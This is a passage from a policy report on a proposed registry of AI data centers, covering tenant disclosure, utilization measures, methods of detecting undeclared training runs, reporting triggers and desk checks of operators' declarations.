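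Under the rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review. The rule doesn't create a government list of tenants, but a registry could ask for the same records, so foreign sites would already have done much of the work. However, the rule governs exports and later transfers abroad. It does not seem to cover a Chinese-owned company that rents chips on a campus in the United States, because those chips never leave the country.

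The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority. BIS now says that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited these rentals, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. If a court rejected the new rule, data centers could lose their main legal reason to carry out these checks unless Congress had passed one of the bills.

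### How customers could stay hidden

A customer can rent through a shell company. If a restricted firm set up a company in Singapore to rent 5,000 chips, the operator would have a real legal name and contract but would not know who would be using the chips. The operator could ask for the ownership chain, the source of the payments and the employer of everyone with administrator access. If that took 20 hours per customer at the Energy Information Administration's rate of $94.94 an hour, checking the campus's three tenants and the cloud company's largest customer would cost about $7,600. Checking 10,000 short-term customers would cost $19 million, which is a good reason to check only large customers.

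A developer could also split an order among several accounts or providers. For example, it could rent 3,900 chips from each of three cloud companies and stay below the 4,000-chip threshold at each one. If linked, the three clusters could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 99 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

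BIS partly addresses this by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Data centers run by three unrelated cloud companies might not meet that definition. A registry could instead require every provider to report customers with more than 1,000 chips, and then add up the total for each ultimate parent company. Company names can vary between filings, so providers should use legal entity identifiers, the 20-character codes that financial regulators already use. On the example campus, this would add at most six names, because the short-term customers share only 6,600 chips. The main drawback is that the government would hold confidential information about many more companies that pose no particular concern.

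Tenants can also rent out their chips without telling anyone. The registry could give each reseller a number, require it to name its own large customers, and make suppliers ban unregistered subletting in their contracts. Enforcing these rules could be expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, the cloud company would lose $432,000 for each day it cut off its largest customer. It would have a strong incentive not to ask who was really using the chips, so the penalty for ignoring an obvious warning sign would have to be larger than the lost rent.

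A tenant might also train a model for a client who never gets access to the chips. The tenant list would then be accurate but omit the client. BIS requires a licence when a foreign data center's customer uses the capacity to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A registry could ask tenants to name any client for whom they use more than 4,000 chips. Officials would struggle to detect a false answer, since the chips, payments and logins could all belong to the tenant.

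### Confidentiality

Leases and cloud contracts often forbid either side from disclosing their terms. A statute could override those clauses for filings with the regulator, as tax and export laws already do. The parties might still have to amend some contracts, especially where a foreign law also protects the information.

Competitors could learn more from the dates and chip counts than from the names. If a rival knew that the startup had 7,560 chips until February, it could guess when the startup planned to finish training. A landlord with that information could raise the rent just before the contract ended. To reduce this risk, the public register might list the three tenants in ranges of 4,000 to 10,000 chips, 10,000 to 25,000 and over 25,000. Officials would still need the exact numbers to confirm a total of 50,400 chips, because those ranges would fit any site with more than 39,000.

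A cloud company that rents halls from a competing operator would not want to give that operator its customer list, so it should be able to send the names directly to the registrar. The operator would report only the cloud company's registry number, halls and chip count, and the registrar would match the two filings. Any tenant could file its own parent company and purpose in the same way. The registrar would have more work, because it would have to follow up with several companies about one site, but the operator would not have to vouch for facts it couldn't check.

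Foreign intelligence services would be interested in a list of which AI developers use which buildings. A registry could store tenants' names separately from site addresses and link them only by ID numbers, so that someone who stole one database would have the names or the addresses, but not both. Few officials should have access to both. Government tenants with classified work could file through an office with security clearance, and the main register would show only the size of their holdings.

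Some customers may move abroad rather than give their names. A former congressman makes a related argument about export controls in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted for the 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says the law encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He fears new chip restrictions will have the same effect, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But US controls already limit what American companies can sell in China, so those shipments are weak evidence of whether customers would leave to avoid a confidential filing.

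Cloud companies have better grounds for complaint when a rule loses them customers. Udinmwen quotes a reaction to Nvidia's revenue condition, that it "will definitely hurt business". A registry that only recorded names would be much less of a burden for most customers, although those with something to hide might still leave. They would have fewer places to go if the duty also covered US cloud companies' data centers abroad, since Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated about half, by value, of the non-US data center projects in their sample. But extending the duty abroad would also put US companies at a disadvantage against local competitors that could promise not to give their customers' names to the US government.

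## Reporting how much the chips are used

A list of tenants shows who controls the chips, but not what they do with them. The startup on the example campus could be training a model on its 7,560 chips or leaving them idle. To find out, a registry would have to ask about utilization, the share of installed capacity that tenants use. Companies use that word for at least four different measures, and for the same site in the same month, the highest can be more than twice the lowest.

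### Four measures of utilization

| Measure | What it counts | Who can observe it | Example campus, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated | Hours for which a customer has a chip | The company that rents out the chips | 95% |
| Chips busy | Hours in which a chip is running any program | Whoever administers the servers | 80% |
| Arithmetic done | Operations performed, as a share of the theoretical maximum | The tenant, from its training software; administrators, from counters in the chips | 40% |
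| Energy drawn | Energy used by the IT equipment, as a share of what it would use at full load | The data center company; the utility, roughly | 80% |

September has 720 hours, so the campus's 50,400 chips had 36.3 million chip-hours available. All four percentages cover the whole site for the whole month.

The allocated share is 95% because the cloud company in Building B had no customers for an average of 2,520 of its chips. The data center company would have reported 100%, since it had leased every hall. The form should therefore count a chip as allocated only if somebody further down the chain can use it.

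The reported share of time that chips are busy usually comes from a standard Nvidia monitoring tool, and it can be badly misleading. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, note that a job can show 100% while using only one of a chip's 108 processing units. They monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs with more detailed counters for ten days in 2024 and found that only 29% of its computing capacity was in use, although jobs that needed several GPUs typically waited two days to start. Chemists and chemical engineers submitted most of the jobs, and 95% of all jobs asked for a single GPU, so a cluster built to train large models should use considerably more of its capacity.

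AI developers usually measure arithmetic as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, define it as

MFU = tokens processed per second × operations needed per token ÷ peak operations per second.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the AI developer in Building A is training a model with 10¹² parameters and processes five million tokens a second. This takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 40% of the 7.6 × 10¹⁹ that the developer's chips can theoretically do.

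The data center company can't do this calculation, because it knows neither the size of the model nor the number of tokens. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters. The method multiplies the share of time that a chip's matrix units are working by the chip's clock speed relative to its maximum. An administrator can read both figures from the chip's counters without seeing the tenant's code. The method also catches mistakes. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54%, but the counters showed 26%, because the training software had miscounted the operations. But the counters don't show how many operations a percentage represents. If the chips were using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, 40% would mean twice as many operations, so operators would also have to declare the number format.

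*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) explains that two figures with the same name can also have different denominators. If a program uses 66 of a chip's 132 processing units and gets 80% of the maximum from each, its utilization is 80% averaged over the active units but 40% averaged over the whole chip.

A chip can use a lot of energy while doing little arithmetic, because it still draws power while it waits for data. When Enskat and Wiesner trained models on GPUs with one text at a time, MFU was below 1.3%, but the GPUs drew about 60% as much power as they did with 128 texts at a time. In normal training, power rises roughly in line with MFU, and a formula relating the two, fitted to each GPU model, was off by about 10% on average. An official could therefore estimate arithmetic from electricity use, but would first need to know which chips the site has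 and that they were being used for training.

The maximum also needs a definition. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which the servers peaked at 8.4 kW, although the manufacturer rated them at 10.2 kW. An operator that divided by the rated power would report at most 82%.

### From chip-hours to a training run

A regulator mainly needs utilization to work out how large a model someone could have trained. If the AI developer uses its 30,240 chips, 60% of the campus, for 90 days, that comes to 65.3 million chip-hours. At 40% of the theoretical maximum, the total is

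65.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.40 = 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is enough for a very large training run. After 38 days, the developer would pass 10²⁶ operations, the 2023 executive order's threshold for reporting a model.

Using the allocated or busy share in place of arithmetic utilization would greatly inflate the result. The 95% allocated share would give 5.6 × 10²⁶, and the 80% busy share would give 4.7 × 10²⁶. Pedersen and colleagues report that arithmetic utilization for training on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, and they describe 35–50% as healthy. Between 20% and 50%, the developer's total ranges from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 2.9 × 10²⁶, all above the order's threshold. An official who knows the chip-hours and the chip model can therefore usually work with a rough utilization figure.

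Chips often redo calculations during training because they don't have enough memory to store the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Hardware counters include the repeated operations but MFU does not, so the form should specify which total to report. Otherwise, a company could explain away an undeclared job as repeated work.

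### Five levels of detail

The table shows how much information a registry could ask for, with entries for September. It assumes that the AI developer and the startup spent the month training models, and that the cloud company's largest customer was running finished ones.

| Level | Entry for the example campus | What it would establish, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly average for the site | 40% of peak arithmetic | The most that anyone could have trained there |
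| Chip-hours per tenant | AI developer 21.8 million; cloud company 7.3 million; startup 5.4 million | Who had enough computing for a large run |
| Chip-hours by type of work | Training 27.2 million; inference 4.3 million; unknown 2.9 million | How much went into building models |
| Register of large jobs | Two training jobs, one on 30,240 chips and one on 7,560 | Who trained a large model, and roughly how large |
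| Full training records | Saved copies of the model, training data, settings and random seed | That the declared run really took place |

An operator could falsify the monthly average by altering the readings, because the monitoring software runs on machines that the operator or its tenants control. Even an accurate average doesn't show whether the chips ran one job or thousands.

Chip-hours per tenant are harder to fake when the tenant rents its chips. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it would need false invoices to match a false declaration. But the AI developer in Building A owns its chips, so nobody bills it for chip-hours, and the only evidence for its figure would be its own statement and the electricity meters in its halls.

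The next two levels are what Scher and Thiergart call a low-detail registry, in which data center operators record each job's size, its project and model, and whether it was training or inference. They think someone could probably fake both the registry and the chip measurements meant to support it, so it would give no strong guarantees. A developer could also avoid reporting a large job by splitting it up. If the registry covered only jobs of at least 10²⁵ operations, the developer in Building A could split its 90-day run into 30 three-day jobs of 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations each, and none would be registered. To prevent this, the registry could require operators to name the model that every training job started from, and add up the operations of all the jobs that led to the same model.

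A hostile state could coordinate false reports at its own data centers, but a company hiding a training run on 30,240 chips would have to trust the engineers who knew about it to keep quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programs one of the methods closest to being ready for use, although their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

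With full training records, an official could repeat part of the run by training a saved copy of the model on the recorded data for a short stretch and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of the 90-day run would take 1,000 chips about 27 days. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model with 10¹² parameters takes up two terabytes, so saving a copy every hour for 90 days would fill 4.3 petabytes.

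Scher and Thiergart estimate that operators could start keeping such records within a year. The re-running method would take one to five years to develop, and a data center that both sides trusted to do it securely could take up to six. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove that only the declared training could have produced the saved copies. Baker and colleagues list the detection of code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as a related unsolved problem.

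Accurate records of one run would not reveal a second run that the developer left out. Officials could look for undeclared runs by subtracting the declared jobs from the total computation the site could have done, a method called compute accounting. On the example campus, the declared training and inference leave 4.8 million chip-hours in September, used by the cloud company's short-term customers or left unrented. At 40% of peak, that would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ would need about six such months. Baker and colleagues would estimate the total from power meters and other sensors so that it did not depend on the operator's own figures.

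The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than any of these levels. It would require countries to accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at declared sites, with methods that include re-running declared jobs. A domestic registry could leave the full records with the developer and collect only a hash, as with the list of serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart would keep the records encrypted except inside the trusted data center, because they contain the model itself.

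### When training consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning has made it harder to divide chip-hours into training and inference. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the first model to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the chip-hours.

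Suppose the AI developer spent September on reinforcement learning, with 80% of its chip-hours going to the model's attempts and 20% to adjusting the model. If it classified each hour by what the chips were doing, it would report 17.4 million hours of inference and only 4.4 million of training, which would make it look like a company that mostly serves customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because developers can also make finished models more capable by using more computing power when the models answer.

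A registry could classify chip-hours by purpose instead. Any hour spent producing material to train a model would count as training, even if the chips were only generating text. That would put all 21.8 million hours in the right category, but converting them to operations at the usual 40% of peak would give too high a total. Scher and Thiergart note that memory speed limits chips more than arithmetic does when a model is generating text. If the chips ran at only 10% of peak during the attempts and 40% during the adjustments, the month's total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 7.8 × 10²⁵ at 40% for every hour.

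### Recognizing training from outside

In principle, officials could check the declared type of work by measuring the chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify work as training, inference or unrelated to AI. But *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggested that cloud companies could make rough classifications from data they already collect for billing, and compare them with what customers declared.

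In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On ordinary, undisguised work, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training. At that rate, about 390 of the cloud company's 12,600 chips would appear to be training even if none of them were.

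One drawback of built-in counters is that the operator's software reads them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models the classifier had not seen. They used a single H200, so their result may not hold for other chips.

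Putting a probe on every chip of a large campus would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter for a whole facility could detect. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they tested it only on simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger it.

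All three groups found that disguise can make training harder to recognize, so these methods are better suited to catching careless mislabeling than deliberate evasion. Reinforcement learning may be hard to recognize even without disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three ways of training, but not reinforcement learning, and the simulated rhythm would probably be missing while a model was writing its attempts.

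Ordinary power meters give weaker clues about how the chips are used. ARI notes that demand from inference rises and falls with user activity. If the developer in Building A declared that it was only answering customers' questions, but its halls drew the same power at 4 a.m. as at noon, an official would have reason to ask why, though the developer might have customers in other time zones.

### Whether to ask at all

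Utilization is probably the most intrusive item a registry could require, after tenants' names. A competitor could learn more about a developer's training schedule from monthly chip-hours than from contract dates. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever holds the data.

The figures are also imprecise. At the time of the review that Pedersen and colleagues describe, NVIDIA had no MFU figures for about 80% of the GPU-hours on the clusters it examined. If a leading chip maker had trouble measuring its own clusters, a registrar should not expect precise percentages from hundreds of operators. The figures go out of date quickly, too. The developer could start its 90-day run in February, finish in May and not report the run until the following January, when the model might already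 be in use.

A regulator can tell very little from capacity alone about what anyone is building. At 40% of peak, the example campus could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. That is enough for 15 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, but the operator could instead use the same 50,400 chips to answer questions all year with models trained elsewhere. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a registry's record of the chips is not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

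Most objections are to detailed or frequent reports. A registry could ask for each large tenant's chip-hours once a year, and for a separate notice when a training job passes 28 million chip-hours. That is about 10²⁶ operations on the campus's original chips at 40% of peak. Operators would not have to report a percentage. Officials would need a different limit for each chip model, since a chip twice as fast would perform the same number of operations in 14 million chip-hours.

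## Keeping the declaration current

If a registry had collected declarations every January, its record would have been badly out of date by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center on January 1 of that year was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. By December 23 it was Amazon's New Carlisle site, with the computing power of 470,000. The January declarations might not have included New Carlisle at all, since Epoch shows no working chips there as late as May.

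### How fast a record goes stale

*Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5 times a year. More recent growth at the top looks faster. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024. That estimate rests on only ten observations, and most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 when Epoch AI varied the data at random to reflect likely errors. Across the industry, 2.5 still looks about right, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing at that rate.

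The table shows how far a declaration would be out just before the operator replaced it.

| Growth per year | Yearly filing | Quarterly filing | Monthly filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 2.3 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 3.3 times | 3.3 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| 5.1 times | 5.1 | 1.50 | 1.15 |

These factors assume that operators file on the last day of each period. If they had 30 days to prepare a quarterly filing, the old one would be four months out of date when the new one arrived. With growth of 3.3 times a year, the factor would then rise from 1.35 to 1.49.

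Individual sites don't grow this smoothly. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 had no computing capacity on September 8, 2025, and 280,000 H100-equivalents on October 19. Meta's Prometheus site went from 92,000 in mid-October to 410,000 in mid-January. Epoch warns that dates like these could be off by six months, so the jumps may have been less sudden. Amazon's Madison site stayed at 210,000 from June 2025 to June 2026. Capacity can also fall. Colossus 1 dropped from 280,000 to 210,000 between July and September 2025 and was back at 280,000 by November, so two yearly filings made in July would have shown no change.

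### Three ways to update a record

With fixed periods, every operator files on the same dates whether or not anything has changed. Madison's operator would have sent the same chip count four quarters in a row. This makes a missing filing easy to notice. If operators file only when something changes, the registrar can't tell an operator with nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

When a site grows in jumps, notice on change updates the registry much faster than periodic filing does. It also captures events that begin and end between two filing dates. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the example campus about 23 days, so it could start and finish within one quarter.

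An automatic feed sends data from a meter or the operator's equipment database without anyone filling in a form. This works well for electricity, because the utility usually owns the meter, but less well for chips, because the operator controls the database and can edit it. Hourly power readings could also reveal when a developer starts and stops training, and any connection between a government computer and a data center gives hackers another way to break in. Sending monthly totals over a link that only lets data out of the data center would reduce both risks. Someone would still have to check the readings, since a stuck meter can look like a steady load.

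A registry would probably need all three: periodic filings as a baseline, notices for large changes, and a feed for power.

### A rhythm for each item

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a target detection time for each category of nuclear material and uses it to decide how often to inspect, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives two of these targets: detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Inspectors have more time with low-enriched uranium because it would need much more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon.

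The same reasoning works for a compute registry. Officials need frequent updates on items that can change quickly and matter soon afterwards.

| Item | Regular filing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Location, buildings and contact | Confirm once a year | Buildings stay where they are |
| Owners and lenders | Confirm once a year | Sales are rare, and a separate notice would cover them |
| Chips | Every quarter, by model and hall | Deliveries and failures happen all year |
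| Network | Once a year | Cabling changes slowly, even if switch settings don't |
| Power | Every month | Utilities already read the meter and send a bill |
| Tenants | Every quarter | Some contracts last only three months |
| Utilization | Once a year, in chip-hours per large tenant | Officials mostly need it to look back |

Even monthly chip counts would be too slow to warn officials of a 23-day training run, and counting every chip that often would be expensive. The registry would therefore depend on triggers for anything urgent.

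### Changes that cannot wait

A trigger is a change that the operator must report to the registry before the next regular filing. The sizes and deadlines below are proposals based on the example campus.

| Change | Size | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New hall | Any hall for accelerators | 90 days before first power |
| Closed hall | Any | 15 days after |
| Change of control | 25% of votes, or the right to appoint most of the board | 30 days before a sale; two days after a lender steps in |
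| Chips added | 5% of the last declared total or 10¹⁹ operations a second, whichever is smaller | 15 days after |
| Chips removed | Same as for chips added | 14 days before they leave |
| New link between sites | 1 terabit a second, or any speed if one job will use both sites | Before first use |
| New major tenant | 10¹⁹ operations a second for a week; 300 chips if the parent is in a restricted country | Before the tenant gets access |
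| More power | 5 MW of extra supply or on-site generation | 15 days after signing |
| Chips lost or stolen | One server | 24 hours after discovery |

Advance notice makes sense when notice after the fact would come too late to be useful. If operators had 30 days to report a new tenant, the tenant could finish a large training run and leave before its name reached the registry. An inspector can't examine chips that have already gone abroad. Before a company is sold, the old owners are still there to answer questions.

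Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for new halls. Draft rules from the UK government would require the operator of a repurposed nuclear facility to submit its as-built design at least 200 days before nuclear material first arrives. Operators would have to report most other design changes within 15 days of making them, down from 30 now. Inspectors presumably want to see a building before it is full of equipment they can't move. Early inspection would help in a data hall too, since cables are easier to trace before the tenant restricts access.

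Data center operators should not find it difficult to file 90 days before first power. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is finished when it estimates opening dates from satellite images, so the building would typically have had a roof for two months by the time the operator filed.

Advance notice should not come with a waiting period, though. If the cloud company on the example campus had to wait a week before giving its largest customer access to 6,000 chips, it would lose about $3 million in rent at $3 per chip-hour. The company should be free to hand over access as soon as it has filed, since a registrar who can't refuse a filing has little reason to make the customer wait.

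Operators can't give advance notice of a theft, a failed loan or an emergency shutdown. They could report deliveries in advance, but shipments are often late, and the chips will still be in the data hall two weeks after they arrive.

### Clocks in existing rules

| Rule | When operators or companies report |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |
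| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Once a year, for the previous year |
| H.R. 9183 (bill) | Once a year |
| EU data center database | Once a year |
| California's AB 1577 | Energy once a year; address and contact at energization or after a change |
| NERC's draft standards | IT equipment and its expected uses at least every 13 months |
| BIS's November 2026 rule | Every month, for certain chip exports without a licence |
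| Australia's infrastructure register | 30 days after a change |
| UK draft nuclear rules | 200 days before first use of a repurposed facility; 15 days after most other design changes |

The yearly rules mostly cover energy and environmental statistics, for which the agency wants annual totals. Yearly updates would be too slow for chips and tenants. The Australian deadline seems reasonable for changes in ownership, but it is longer than the 23 days the example campus would need to complete a large training run.

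### Growing in small steps

A percentage trigger is easy to evade if it compares each month with the one before. Suppose the operator of the example campus adds 4% more chips every month. It never reaches the 5% trigger, but after a year it has

50,400 × 1.04¹² = about 80,700 chips,

an increase of 60%.

A cumulative test compares the current count with the last one the operator declared. The operator must file a notice as soon as the total change reaches 5%, and the count in that notice becomes the new baseline.

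| Month | Chips | Change since last month | Change since last declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,400 | – | – |
| 1 | 52,416 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 54,513 | 4% | 8.2%: notice |
| 3 | 56,693 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 58,961 | 4% | 8.2%: notice |

The operator would file six notices in a year instead of none. Quarterly chip counts would also limit undeclared growth, because three steps of 4% compound to only 12.5%. The power trigger is another check. In month six the campus would need about 152 MW, more than the 150 MW in its utility agreement, so the operator would have to buy more power or install generators.

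Operators could still exploit the details of the test. One hall on the campus holds exactly 5% of the chips, so a rule that applied to changes of "more than 5%" would let the operator add a full hall's worth without notifying the registry. An operator could also replace 2,520 chips with ones twice as fast, which would raise the site's performance by 5% without changing the number of chips. The test should therefore count additions and removals separately and track total operations per second.

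A percentage alone allows too much undeclared growth at the largest sites. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of that is 75,000, or about 30,000 of the example campus's chips. The proposed trigger therefore also has a fixed limit of 10¹⁹ operations a second. A fixed limit is also necessary for sites not yet on the register. An operator with 39,500 chips that adds 1,000 grows by only 2.5%, but it crosses the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second and should file for the first time.

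Ordinary maintenance should not set off the trigger. In the year described earlier, the campus received 1,440 chips and removed 1,008, or 2.9% and 2.0% of its opening stock. Sites with high failure rates would reach the 5% threshold more often, so the rule could exclude from the count faulty chips that the maker replaces with the same model. The operator would still list them in the quarterly filing.

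These updates would take little time. In 2026 the example campus would have needed about five notices: one for Building B, one each for the cloud company and the startup, and two for the arrival and departure of the cloud company's largest customer. Suppose each notice takes three hours, each quarterly filing four, each monthly power report half an hour and the yearly confirmation eight. The total for the year would be 45 hours, or about $4,300 at the Energy Information Administration's rate of $94.94 an hour.

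### Mailbox declarations

A current record can still be false, and an operator that knows an inspector is coming has time to make its records match what the inspector will find. At some nuclear fuel plants, inspectors address this by requiring the operator to commit to its records before it knows when they will visit. The operator enters each day's receipts, production and shipments in a tamper-resistant computer, which inspectors call a mailbox. Inspectors arrive at random times and at short notice, and compare that day's entries with what is in the plant.

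*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification (1994)* describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina. Staff made daily entries for uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies, and IAEA inspectors came eight times to check them. The trial showed that the main parts of the method were practical at a large plant. It did not test whether inspectors would catch a plant trying to cheat.

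The method works only if the items are still there when an inspector arrives, so the plant has to hold them for an agreed time. Boyer and colleagues calculated how long a uranium enrichment plant would have to hold them to give inspectors a 50% chance of detecting a loss of material large enough to cause concern.

| Random inspections a year | Days the plant must hold each item |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
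| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

They thought 10 to 14 inspections would suit both sides. A data center could avoid most of the cost of holding chips by keeping them running during the notice period. If a full hall of 2,520 chips sat idle for 14 days before leaving the example campus, the owner would lose about $2.5 million in rent at $3 per chip-hour. A removal of that size would reach the proposed 5% trigger, so the operator would give 14 days' notice, and inspectors could see the chips while they kept working.

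Mailbox entries would be most useful for facts that software can change in minutes, such as network partitions. Suppose the operator declares every day that its three tenants' networks are separate, but secretly joins them for a 23-day training run. Boyer and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance that at least one random visit falls during an undeclared activity:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − T ÷ T₀)ʳ,

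where T is the number of days the activity lasts, T₀ is the number of days on which it could happen, and r is the number of visits. For 23 days out of 365, inspectors would need 11 visits a year for a chance of just over 50%. For a 90-day run, three visits would give 57%. Both figures assume that an inspector who came on the right day would notice the joined network.

The operator might separate the networks again between the inspector's phone call and arrival. For enrichment plants, Boyer and colleagues propose video cameras that inspectors can turn on when they announce a visit. The closest equivalent on the campus would be a log of every change to the switches, provided the operator can't alter it.

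Each night the operator could send the registrar a hash of its equipment list and network settings, as with the list of serial numbers, and the registrar would record the time. This would not require a special computer on site. The operator should add a random number to each entry before computing the hash. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the hash of a short entry could guess its contents by trying every likely answer.

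A hash proves only that the operator has not changed its account. An operator that lied from the start, and kept the site consistent with the lie, would pass. The method also can't detect sites that were never declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments strengthened the inspection system after Iraq came close to building a weapon despite being inspected.

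### Corrections and late filings

Honest operators will make mistakes, and the registry should make them easy to correct without erasing the original filing. Every entry needs both the date it describes and the date the operator filed it. Suppose the operator of the example campus reports 50,400 chips as of March 31 and finds in June that it counted one rack twice. It would file a new figure of 50,328 for March 31, with the reason, and the registry would keep both figures. The operator would also have to correct the later balances, since each quarter starts from the last one's closing stock.

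The registrar should be more suspicious of corrections that reduce the number of chips than of other changes, because someone could hide a theft by calling the stolen chips a counting error. If a rack is missing, the registrar should treat it as a loss until the operator shows from the serial numbers that it never existed.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered corrections much more narrowly. It set a deadline for completing filings that the department sent back, but none for a company that discovered its own mistake (Federal Register, 2024). That correction would apparently have waited for the next quarterly notice. A compute registry could give operators 14 days from discovery to correct a mistake and charge no penalty if they come forward before an official asks.

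Penalties for late filing should grow with each day of delay and with the size of the site. At $3 per chip-hour, the example campus's chips could earn enough to pay a flat $10,000 fine in about four minutes. Long grace periods are also a problem. H.R. 9183 would let an operator go six months after a warning before the agency could fine it. If the largest sites keep growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the largest site could be 1.8 times as big by the end of that period. The registrar should therefore mark a declaration as overdue as soon as the deadline passes, so that a grid planner or export-control officer doesn't mistake old figures for current ones.

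## Checking a declaration without visiting the site

Officials can find many errors in even an up-to-date declaration from their desks, and it makes sense to start with the easiest checks. They would first see whether the declared items agree with each other, then compare them with records that other companies and agencies hold, and then examine satellite or aerial images of the site. Any discrepancy they still couldn't explain would be a reason to visit.

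### Checking the arithmetic

Many items on the form depend on each other, so a computer could test them as soon as the operator files.

| Test | Calculation for the example campus | Should match |
|---|---|---|
| Halls and racks | 20 halls × 35 racks × 72 chips = 50,400 | Declared chip count |
| Tenants' holdings | 30,240 + 12,600 + 7,560 = 50,400 | Declared chip count |
| Peak power | 50,400 × 1.98 kW × 1.2 = about 120 MW | Declared peak |
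| Monthly energy | 100 MW × 80% × 1.2 × 720 hours = about 69,000 megawatt-hours | September's electricity bill |
| Dates | Building B first had power in January 2026 | No chips running there earlier |

These tests mostly catch mistakes, because a dishonest operator can do the same arithmetic, though it would have to change several numbers at once. Suppose the operator declared 39,000 chips to stay below 10²⁰ operations a second. Those chips would explain a peak of only 93 MW. To explain the other 27 MW, the operator could claim a PUE of 1.55. That is high for a new site but possible, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more.

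The tests are more useful when different parties supply the numbers. On the example campus, the AI developer declares the chips in Building A and the data center company declares the power, so the two would have to agree on false numbers to deceive the registry.

### Records held by others

| Record | What it can contradict | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' and distributors' sales | Chip count, model and origin | Where the chips are now |
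| Customs entries | Number and arrival date of imported chips | What happened to them afterwards |
| Utility meter | Peak and average power, date of first power | Power generated on site |
| Building permits | Floor area, number of buildings, construction stage | What is in the halls |
| Air permits | Number and size of generators and turbines | How many chips they supply |
| Water permits | Type and capacity of cooling | Much about a site with dry cooling |
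| Company accounts | Value of the equipment, owners, leases | Which site the equipment is at |
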